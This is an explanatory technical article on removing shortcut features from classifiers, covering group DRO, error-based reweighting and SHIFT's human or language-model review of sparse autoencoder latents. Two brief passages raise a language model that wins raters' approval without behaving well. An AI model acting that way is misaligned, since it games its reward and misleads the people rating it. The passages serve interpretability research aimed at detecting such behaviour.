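# Using Model Judgment Instead of Unbiased Data to Remove Shortcut Features

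## What is a shortcut feature, and why does removing one usually take special data?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or short biographies into "professor" and "nurse". Engineers usually gather examples labeled with the correct class instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. A training algorithm then adjusts the program until its predictions match the labels. The algorithm will use anything in the input that predicts the label, which may include things the engineers didn't intend it to use.

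A *shortcut feature* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. The *intended feature* is the information the designer wants the classifier to use. A shortcut does no visible harm until the classifier is used on data that differ from its training data, which researchers call *distribution shift*. Most known fixes need extra data in which the shortcut does not predict the label, or annotations that mark the examples where it fails. A smaller body of work relies on a *judge*, either a person or a language model, to decide which features the classifier may use based on what each one means.

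*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on that hospital's scans. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the classifier could guess fairly well from the hospital alone. The token was the shortcut feature, and the signs of disease in the lungs were the intended one.

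In text, a single word can serve as the token. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair and often used words such as "never" or "nobody" in contradictions. A classifier can therefore do well by treating any negation as a contradiction, without comparing the two sentences. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, counted only 1,521 training examples out of 206,175 in which the second sentence contained a negation and still followed from the first.

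Ordinary testing does not catch a model's reliance on a shortcut. Engineers usually test on a random part of their data, which has the same coincidences as the rest. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example from pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules pass the test equally well: going by shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or going by position. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. People would classify by shape, but nothing in the training pictures identifies shape as the intended rule.

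### Repairs that use group labels or balanced data

Researchers measure the damage from a shortcut by splitting the data into groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut value. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

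Their repair, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), needs *group labels*: annotations that give the value of the shortcut feature for each example, beside its class label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples, so 56 images hardly count. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max\{L_1(\theta),\, L_2(\theta),\, \dots,\, L_m(\theta)\}$$

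Here θ is the model's parameters, m is the number of groups, and L₁ to Lₘ are the groups' average training losses. During training, the algorithm shifts weight towards whichever group has a high loss. But a large network can memorise its training data, which drives every group's training loss almost to zero and leaves the objective little to correct. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large parameters. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI, against 60.0% and 65.7% for ordinary training run to the end. The method also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and annotate every training example for it.

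*Balanced data*, also called unbiased data, are data in which the shortcut feature and the class label are uncorrelated. A fairly small amount can be enough to remove the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally, discarded its last layer (the part that turns internal features into a prediction), and fitted a new one on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

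This is because the network had usually learned the intended feature too, but gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. It scored 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. Any method based on judgment depends on this, because removing a shortcut helps only if something useful remains. That is not always the case. When the shortcut was a very simple digit, the intended feature was a photograph of a car or truck, and the two were perfectly correlated, the new last layer could not recover the photograph's class well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that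 it can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

### Inferring the groups from mistakes

Group labels are expensive and often unavailable, so later methods try to infer the groups, mostly from a model's own errors. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues train a first model briefly, so that it learns little beyond the easy pattern. They then train a second model, giving much more weight to the training examples the first one got wrong. A model that relies on backgrounds should misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds. This roughly held on Waterbirds, where the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set but only 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, still below the 91.4% that group DRO reached with full labels.

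This idea has many variants. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain only the model's last layer on a held-back fifth of the training data, giving more weight to examples where the first model assigns a low probability to the correct class. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes environment inference, which searches for a way to split the data into two groups so that the relationship between a first model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible between them. If that model uses only the shortcut, the best split puts the cases where the shortcut and label agree in one group and the cases where they disagree in the other.

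Most of these methods still need some group labels to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned theirs for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. In *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoid using group labels even for this step by choosing settings on inferred environments. But inferred groups can be poor. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined the labels inferred by SpRAy, a method that looks for clusters in the explanations of a model's predictions. In more complex datasets, the few unusual examples may have differed too much from one another to form a recognisable cluster.

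### Why ambiguous data cannot identify the shortcut

All of these repairs need *counterexamples*, cases in which the shortcut predicts the wrong class. Data without counterexamples are *ambiguous* because the shortcut and the intended feature predict the label equally well. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a clear example made from a collection of online biographies. The task is to recognise the profession, and the training set contains only male professors and female nurses.

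The profession rule answers with the person's profession, while the gender rule answers "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. Both score 100% in training and would do the same on any test set drawn from the same source. On a balanced set of 1,000 biographies, with 250 each of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, the profession rule still scores 100%. The gender rule gets only the male professors and female nurses right, so it scores 50% overall and 0% on both female professors and male nurses. A real classifier that the researchers trained on the ambiguous set behaved more like the gender rule. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%.

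Suppose the training set had been a little less tidy. Let it contain 1,000 biographies, of which 50 are counterexamples: 25 male nurses and 25 female professors beside 475 male professors and 475 female nurses. The gender rule now scores 95% in training and the profession rule 100%, so the two are no longer tied. Error-based methods also have something to work with. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for the share of counterexamples among a first model's errors:

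$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here, ρ is the fraction of cases where the shortcut and the label agree, and ε is how often the first model departs from the shortcut. If ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, then 50 of every 1,000 cases are counterexamples, where the shortcut and the label disagree. The model gets 49 of those 50 wrong and 19 of the other 950, so counterexamples make up 72% of its errors. If a second round of training counts each error twenty times, the counterexamples' share of the total weight rises from 5% to about 43%.

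Someone who has the gender labels can be more exact. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) weight each example by the frequency its group would have if class and shortcut were independent, divided by the group's actual frequency. Here each male nurse or female professor gets a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10, and everyone else gets 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, so each of the four groups counts as 250 people.

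These methods all stop working without the 50 counterexamples. In the formula, ρ becomes 1 and the share of counterexamples drops to zero. The first model may still make mistakes, but only on male professors and female nurses, and giving those examples extra weight does not help separate profession from gender. Makar and colleagues explicitly assume that every combination of class and shortcut occurs, since reweighting cannot fill an empty group. Environment inference has no disagreeing cases to place on one side of its split. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own, and it skips any class where it finds none. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features shared by examples of different classes that receive the same prediction, which requires held-out examples that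 the model gets wrong.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) joined a picture of a digit to a photograph of a car or truck so that the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, then tested on data where digit and photograph were independent. Ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice all did no better than guessing. Their own method got above 75%, but it used extra data. It trains one network with two outputs that both fit the training labels, and pushes the outputs to disagree on unlabelled examples in which the correlation is broken. One output comes to follow the digit and the other the photograph. A few further labels are then used to choose which output to keep, though one label was enough in this experiment.

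They also mention a way to choose without any new label. A heat map of one training image shows that one output responds to the digit and the other to the photograph. A person who knows that the task is about vehicles can then act as a judge and pick the right output.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone can never establish which feature is reliable, even when the data include counterexamples where the features disagree. Suppose data are pooled equally from two hospitals, with two yes-or-no features whose errors are independent. Feature A matches the label 75% of the time overall, and feature B 85%. In one case, A matches 75% of the time in both hospitals, while B matches 80% in one and 90% in the other. In the other case, B matches 85% of the time in both, while A matches 80% in one and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both cases.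 A classifier meant to work in a third hospital should use A in the first case and B in the second, but nobody can tell which case it is without knowing which hospital each patient came from.

Error-based methods avoid the need for special data by assuming that whatever a first model mainly relies on is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, environment inference, on coloured digits. Accuracy after the shift was 67.2% when shape was the reliable feature and colour the shortcut, but 17.8% when they swapped the roles, because the method discarded colour again. So these methods already contain a judgment about which feature to distrust, but it is fixed and made without regard to what the features mean.

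Without counterexamples in the training data, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, either from new data or from knowledge of what the task is about. *Sparse Feature Circuits* argues on principle for using knowledge of the task, because an unintended signal is a problem regardless of how well it predicts the label. In its proposed method, SHIFT, a person inspects a classifier's internal features and removes the irrelevant ones. On the biographies, SHIFT nearly eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender.

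### Three questions a judge might answer

It is less clear what the judge should decide. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some researchers define it by its failure under distribution shift, others by its lack of a causal link to the label. These definitions give the judge two different questions, and the professor-and-nurse example suggests a third.

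- **Is the feature causal?** A *causal feature* influences the outcome that the classifier predicts. An *anti-causal feature* is one that the outcome influences, as a disease influences its symptoms.
- **Is it part of what the label means?** Caring for patients on a ward is part of what it is to be a nurse. Being a woman is not.
- **Is it stable?** A *stable feature* keeps the same relation to the label in new conditions, whether or not it is causal.

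The answers often differ:

| Feature and label | Causal? | Part of the meaning? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about a person's work; profession | No, an effect | Yes | Mostly |
| Gender; profession | Arguably, in part | No | No, it varies by place and period |
| Chest drain on an X-ray; collapsed lung | No, an effect of treatment | No | No, it is absent before treatment |
| Hospital token; pneumonia | No | No | Only while the same hospitals keep similar patients |

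The biographies show how badly a judge can go wrong by asking whether a feature causes the label. A nurse's biography mentions a surgical ward because she is a nurse, and deleting the sentence would not change her job. Such words are effects of the profession, and they are exactly what the classifier should use, but a judge who kept only causes would remove all of them. The same judge might hesitate to remove gender, since social expectations do steer men and women into different jobs, and could end up keeping the one feature that should be removed.

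Researchers make different assumptions about whether the intended features are causes or effects of the label. Makar and colleagues assume that the label produces the input, as the kind of bird in front of the camera determines what the photograph shows, so the intended feature is an effect. Lin and colleagues aim to keep the features that directly cause the label, on the grounds that the label's dependence on them survives any outside change that doesn't alter the mechanism producing the label. Each choice makes sense for some tasks. Whether causal features hold up better in practice is an empirical question.

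A looser causal test still doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate features. Qiu and colleagues call a feature spurious if it is correlated with the label but not causally related to it. This definition would accept effects of the label, including the features in the biographies, but it would also accept a chest drain. Lee and colleagues mention a set of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had this thin tube in the chest to treat it, so a classifier could learn to look for the tube. The disease leads to both the tube and the visible collapse. But the collapse is the condition being labeled, while the tube is missing in untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

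Whether a feature is stable depends on where the classifier will be used. If a group of hospitals used the pneumonia classifier only on its own patients, and the mix of patients never changed, the metal token would keep predicting pneumonia. It would then not be a shortcut by the definition given at the start, though few doctors would want a diagnosis based on it. A judge who has only a feature's name therefore needs to be told something about the conditions of use to decide whether the feature is stable.

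The question about meaning works best for the biographies and less well for other tasks. In natural language inference, a "never" in the second sentence can be what makes it a contradiction. The shortcut is to treat the word as evidence of contradiction without reading the rest, so a judge who must accept or reject the word entirely has no good option. The question hardly applies to forecasts. Age and blood pressure are not part of what "died within a year" means, yet a doctor would want both in a model that predicts it. The judge must instead consider causes or guess what will stay stable.

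## How can a person's judgment remove a shortcut from inside a classifier?

In SHIFT, the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a person judges the features inside a trained classifier rather than the words or images that go into it. A classifier that follows the profession rule and one that follows the gender rule give the same answers on ambiguous data, but their internal features may differ. *Sparse Feature Circuits* mentions a more serious case than biographies. Developers often train language models on human ratings. On questions that raters can check, a model that behaves well and a model that only wins the raters' approval earn the same reward. The two would behave differently on harder questions, but raters can't reliably label those, so balanced data might be impossible to collect.

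### How SHIFT finds the features to inspect

The researchers tested SHIFT on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters. A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and updates that list layer by layer. To make a classifier, they averaged the activations in the second-to-last layer over all the words in each biography, then fitted a linear classifier, called the head, to these averages.

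The individual numbers in an activation list, called neurons, are hard to interpret. One neuron in the experiment seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but also to words with capital letters or numbers. The researchers therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active units, many of which a person can interpret. These units are called *latents*. An autoencoder splits an activation list x as follows:

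$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each latent i has a fixed direction vᵢ, and fᵢ(x), which is zero for most latents, measures how strongly the latent is active. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to capture. The researchers trained autoencoders for several points in every layer and for the *embeddings*, the model's first representation of each word, before it uses context. More than half a million latents feed into the head, too many for a person to read.

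SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Have a person read what each of these latents responds to and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero on every input, which researchers call *ablation*.
4. If necessary, retrain the head on the same training data.

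In the first step, a latent's effect is the amount by which the classifier's loss rises without it:

$$\text{effect of } a = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

Here a is the latent's value on biography x, and m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. Measuring each latent's effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent on every biography, so the researchers estimated it from gradients. A latent's gradient is the rate at which m changes when the latent changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients of many latents at once. Multiplying the gradient by the change from the latent's current value to zero gives a rough estimate of its effect.

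This estimate can be far off when the classifier is already confident. Suppose a latent for the word "she" has the value 2, and the classifier's log-odds for "nurse" are twice the latent's value. On a nurse's biography, the loss is 0.018 with the latent and 0.693 without it, so the true effect is 0.675. But the classifier is 98% sure of its answer, and a slight change in the latent hardly matters, so the rough estimate is only 0.07. The researchers used a more expensive method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between zero and the current value:

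$$\text{estimated effect} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\frac{k}{10}a}$$

In the example, this gives 0.77, which is close enough for ranking latents. The researchers added up each latent's estimated effects over the words of each biography, averaged these totals over all the biographies, and kept the 67 latents whose average was above a threshold.

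This ranking can't separate gender from profession on ambiguous data, because a large effect shows only that the classifier uses a latent, not whether it should.

### What the person saw, and what happened to the classifier

For each of the 67 latents, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and the words it made the model more likely to produce. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN", "nurse" and other nursing words. Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to the task, which suggests that the classifier relied on information it shouldn't use. They didn't need any labeled examples of male nurses to make these judgments.

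The passages came from a large general collection of text, not from the biographies. They had no labels for profession or gender, but a collection that large presumably includes some male nurses, and it certainly contains "she" in passages unrelated to nursing. SHIFT therefore still needs outside data, though it doesn't need labeled counterexamples.

The researchers tested the result on balanced biographies, and repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. All figures are percentages:

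| Classifier | Pythia-70M, accuracy | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

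On Pythia, SHIFT also lowered the share of answers that matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, and retraining lowered it to 52.0%. A perfect profession classifier's answers would match gender 50% of the time.

Retraining the head after the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 89.0%, about three points below the classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining could easily have undone the repair, because gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training data. If the head could still have read gender from the remaining activations, it would probably have learned to use it again. The researchers retrained only the head, though, and retraining the whole network might have restored what they had removed.

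Gemma's classifier needed the retraining, because removing 43 of 46 latents left its worst-group accuracy at 50.0%. Retraining raised it to 92.9%. The researchers did use the balanced data for one choice, which was the layer to attach the head to. Many of Gemma's layers worked equally well on the ambiguous data, so they picked the one where the original classifier did worst on balanced data, to leave the most room for improvement. The gain at a typical layer might be smaller.

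### How good were the judgments?

To check the person's choices, the researchers made a second selection using the balanced data. They measured which latents in the same list contributed most to predicting gender, and removed as many as the person had. On Pythia, this selection matched SHIFT's average accuracy of 88.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for SHIFT. On Gemma, the data-driven selection did better on both measures. *Sparse Feature Circuits* concludes that the person's choices were optimal or close to it.

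The comparison shows that a person without gender labels can do about as well as a simple rule that uses them, but the test is easier than it looks because the two selections must overlap heavily. Any two selections of 55 latents from a list of 67 share at least 43. On Gemma, any two selections of 43 from 46 share at least 40. The data-driven rule also doesn't set an upper limit on performance, because it ranks latents by how much they help predict gender and ignores how much they help predict profession. This may be why a person could beat it on Pythia.

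Removing random latents had no effect, which suggests that the researchers drew them from the autoencoders as a whole, since a random 55 from the list of 67 would have included at least 43 of the ones the person removed. So this control shows that the first step finds latents that matter, but gives little evidence about the second, the person's judgments. A stricter test of those judgments would remove a random 55 from the 67, or all 67, and then retrain. The researchers had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut, so this experiment did not test their claim that someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is can use SHIFT.

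The readability of the latents clearly mattered. On average, volunteers rated the interpretability of the latents most important to the biography classifier 81.5 out of 100, and that of the most important neurons 36.0. These volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the latents harder to read. The study's researchers tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none. Even with the help of balanced data, removing neurons raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession.

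A person can only judge what the autoencoder captures. In Pythia, the autoencoders failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and SHIFT leaves that part in place. In Gemma, some latents were active mainly on the marker that opens a text. They could have large effects on the output, but the researchers couldn't interpret them and left them in. A shortcut in the uncaptured variance or in these latents would remain in the classifier.

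A more specialised autoencoder may help. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used five biographies to retrieve similar text from Pythia's training data, then trained the autoencoders further on that text to pick up rarer concepts. When they used these autoencoders in SHIFT, worst-group accuracy rose by 12.5%. But they used balanced data, not a person's judgment, to choose which latents to remove. The gain therefore shows that the autoencoders separated gender from profession better, but not that a person would have found the right latents.

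*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a standard benchmark for autoencoders, adapted from SHIFT, that removes the latents encoding a shortcut and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A high score means that the autoencoder has put the shortcut into separate latents, so someone can remove it without harming the rest of the classifier.

The list of latents to remove is also specific to one autoencoder, because training a second one from a different random starting point gives different latents. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched the latents of two such autoencoders by their directions and compared the effects of removing each member of a pair. Across three image-model settings, the two removals had nearly the same effect on the model's output for only 12% to 70% of pairs. If this holds for text too, a person who has judged one autoencoder's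 latents can't simply reuse those decisions for another.

### Would deleting the gendered words have worked as well?

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) argues that the biographies were too easy a test. In the embeddings, the model has not yet combined a word with its context, so a latent there can respond to the word "she" but not to a more abstract idea of gender. Of the 55 latents that the researchers removed, 10 were embedding latents. The critics removed only those 10 and got 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the other 45 helped the worst group less, giving 58.5% on that group and 84% overall.

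If single words matter this much, someone could delete them from the text instead of using the autoencoders. The critics removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. It reached 93.7% accuracy on balanced data and 89.2% on its worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With another model, they trained a classifier directly on the embeddings, without the later layers, and still got 92.7%.

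The first of these results depends on which layer's activations the classifier uses. The critics used an early layer of Pythia. When they used the layer from the original experiment, which the SHIFT researchers had picked for its accuracy on ambiguous data, word deletion gave 86.5%, well above the original classifier but below the 93.1% of SHIFT with retraining. An engineer without balanced data would need some other reason to choose the early layer.

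Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, agreed with the main criticism in a reply to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. He distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT worked as intended, since ablation did not leave enough information about gender for a retrained classifier to recover it, but SHIFT does not beat simpler methods on this task. Marks added that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails.

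Marks saw very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. Without embedding latents, accuracy on the worst group was 58.5%, still far above the original 24.4%, and the Gemma experiment used no embedding latents. But latents in later layers can also respond to single words, so neither result rules out that SHIFT was mostly deleting words. Marks thought only comparing the two methods on other tasks could settle the question.

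He also pointed out an advantage of SHIFT over deleting words. Someone deleting words has to know the shortcut beforehand, but a person reading latents might find one that nobody had noticed. For example, the designers of a classifier that recognises pneumonia from a hospital's metal token might never think to look for the token. The biography experiment can't show how often this would happen, because everyone involved already knew that gender was the shortcut.

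Concept bottleneck probing, a method included in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, is another simple alternative to SHIFT, along with word deletion. A person chooses twenty keywords related to the task, such as "nurse", "surgery" and "tenure", and the classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activations and those of each keyword. Like SHIFT, this method relies on a person's judgment and needs no balanced data, but the person chooses what the classifier may use rather than identifying what it should not use. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% on Pythia and 86.7% on Gemma. SHIFT with retraining did better on both, though on Gemma the keywords achieved most of the same improvement without anyone inspecting a latent.

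The critics' broader complaint is that researchers test SHIFT on concepts that are easy to tell apart, such as gender and profession, or the sentiment of a review and the type of product it is about. They would prefer to see SHIFT distinguish a model that does what people want from one that does what looks good to them. A person can easily see that a latent for "she" has nothing to do with nursing. But a latent for true statements and a latent for statements that people believe would be active on nearly the same passages, and a person reading those passages might not be able to tell which latent is which. SHIFT has people judge what a classifier's latents mean instead of how the classifier behaves, so it only helps when the latents are easier to judge.

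Another commenter objected to the goal itself, arguing that data reflecting reality are not biased, and that a model unable to detect real differences between groups will behave less predictably. The objection doesn't fit this experiment well, since a training set without a single male nurse does not reflect reality. It is stronger when someone edits a general-purpose model that people will use for many tasks. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tested whether such an edit has to destroy a model's knowledge of demographic groups. They reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession in Gemma-2-9B by removing selected latents, and the model recognised the groups associated with names as accurately as before. So editing can at least sometimes remove an unwanted use of a feature without removing the feature everywhere.

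### Finding the latents with a regression

SHIFT's first step becomes expensive in large models because it needs repeated forward and backward passes through the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace it with a method called CircuitLasso. They run the model once on each biography, record the latents at a single layer, and average each latent over the words. They then fit a linear classifier that predicts the profession from these averages, with a penalty on the size of its weights:

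$$\min_A \; L(y, A^\top z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here z is the vector of averaged latents, A contains their weights, y is the correct profession, and L is the prediction loss. The last term is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Because any nonzero weight increases this term, the regression drives most weights to zero or close to it. A person reads the latents with the largest weights, picks out those related to gender, and sets them to zero. The classifier can then make predictions as it is or after retraining.

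Yin and colleagues compared this with their own run of SHIFT on three models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for SHIFT and the second for CircuitLasso:

| Model | Latents selected | Computing time before retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49 / 41 | 258 s / 37 s | 93.1% / 94.2% | 89.0% / 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65 / 55 | 371 s / 47 s | 94.2% / 95.1% | 92.4% / 92.9% |
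| Gemma-2-9B | 71 / 59 | 908 s / 107 s | 96.0% / 96.9% | 90.3% / 91.5% |

CircuitLasso was about seven to eight times as fast and slightly more accurate. Yin and colleagues claim only the gain in speed and treat the accuracy as a side benefit. The keyword-based method, concept bottleneck probing, was competitive here too. On Gemma-2-9B, it also reached 91.5% on the worst group, though its average accuracy was lower, at 94.7%.

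The person can miss a shortcut in a different way with each method. In SHIFT, the edited latents go back into the network together with the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to capture, and that part may still carry the shortcut. CircuitLasso avoids this because its classifier uses only the latents. But when two latents carry nearly the same information, this kind of regression tends to give weight to one and neglect the other. The person might remove the first without seeing the second, and the retrained classifier could then rely on the second. There was little sign of this on the biographies, where the retrained classifiers' gender accuracy stayed between 50.5% and 52.8%.

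The person's task was also narrower, because Yin and colleagues looked specifically for latents related to gender, whereas the SHIFT researchers judged whether each latent was relevant to the profession. Searching for gender latents requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, so it loses the advantage over word deletion that Marks had pointed out. The regression doesn't require this narrower search, and a person could ask the broader question about the same list.

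The computing times don't include the time a person spends interpreting latents, which may well be longer. If reading one latent takes a minute, a person in the Pythia experiment reads for 49 minutes with SHIFT and 41 with CircuitLasso. The regression saves less than four minutes of computing there. On Gemma-2-9B it saves about 13 minutes, and the person still has 59 latents to read.

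## Can a language model replace the person who judges the features?

Reading the latents is probably the slowest part of SHIFT. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to read the latents instead of a person. They wanted to compare autoencoders, not repair classifiers, but their procedure is otherwise SHIFT, so it also gives some evidence about how well a language model can judge latents.

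### What the judge sees and how it decides

As in the original experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on ambiguous data and listed the latents that contributed most to each one's output. For each latent, the judge saw the five passages that activated it most, out of 10,000 random samples of web text. It also saw the five words that the latent made the language model most likely to produce next, called its promoted words. The prompt named the concepts to score, such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse", and included four worked examples. The judge had to summarise the evidence and explain its decision before scoring the latent on each concept:

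| Score | Passages and promoted words |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most are clearly related to the concept |
| 3 | About half are directly related |
| 2 | Some are directly related, and some more are distantly related |
| 1 | None is directly related, but single words are distantly related |
| 0 | None is related, even distantly |

A latent counted as related to a concept if the judge scored it 1 or more. Karvonen and colleagues describe the removal rule in two ways. When they explain SHIFT, they say the program removes the listed latents that the judge finds unrelated to the profession. When they explain how they select latents, they say it picks those that score at least 1 on the concept in question, which for gender would mean removing the latents related to gender. A latent for capital letters, which scores 0 on both concepts, would be removed under the profession rule but kept under the gender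 rule. Only the profession rule could remove a shortcut that nobody has named.

### Scoring the repaired classifier

The researchers measured success by the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

All three accuracies are for balanced data. A_base is the original classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. In the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia, these were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, so the score would be 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86. On Gemma-2-2B, the score without retraining would be 0.30.

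The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide a failure on one group. On Pythia, the person's selection and the selection made with balanced data would both score 0.86, though their worst-group accuracies differed by 13 points.

With the best autoencoder for each task, Karvonen and colleagues raised Pythia's accuracy from 72% to 91% on professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% on architects and journalists. Gemma's classifiers already relied mostly on profession, which left little to repair, so the researchers instead treated profession as the shortcut and gender as the intended feature. On professors and nurses, accuracy at recognising gender rose from 64% to 83%, while accuracy at recognising profession fell from 86% to 65%. This is a good test of an autoencoder, but it also shows that the procedure does not determine which feature is the shortcut, since the researchers specified it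 each time.

### Did the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 60 examples by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both values were above the minimum of 0.4 that the researchers had set. If chance alone would match half the labels, they correspond to 72% and 79% agreement, or about 17 and 13 disagreements in 60. The researchers measured this agreement after rewriting the prompt in response to examples where the judge disagreed with them. Agreement on new latents could therefore be lower.

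The judge's errors were mostly false negatives, in which it scored a latent 0 on a concept related to that latent, so the researchers set the threshold as low as 1. The effect of a false negative depends on the removal rule. If the program removes every latent unrelated to the profession, it loses useful information when the judge misses a relation to nursing. A program that removes only gender-related latents leaves part of the shortcut in place when the judge misses a relation to gender.

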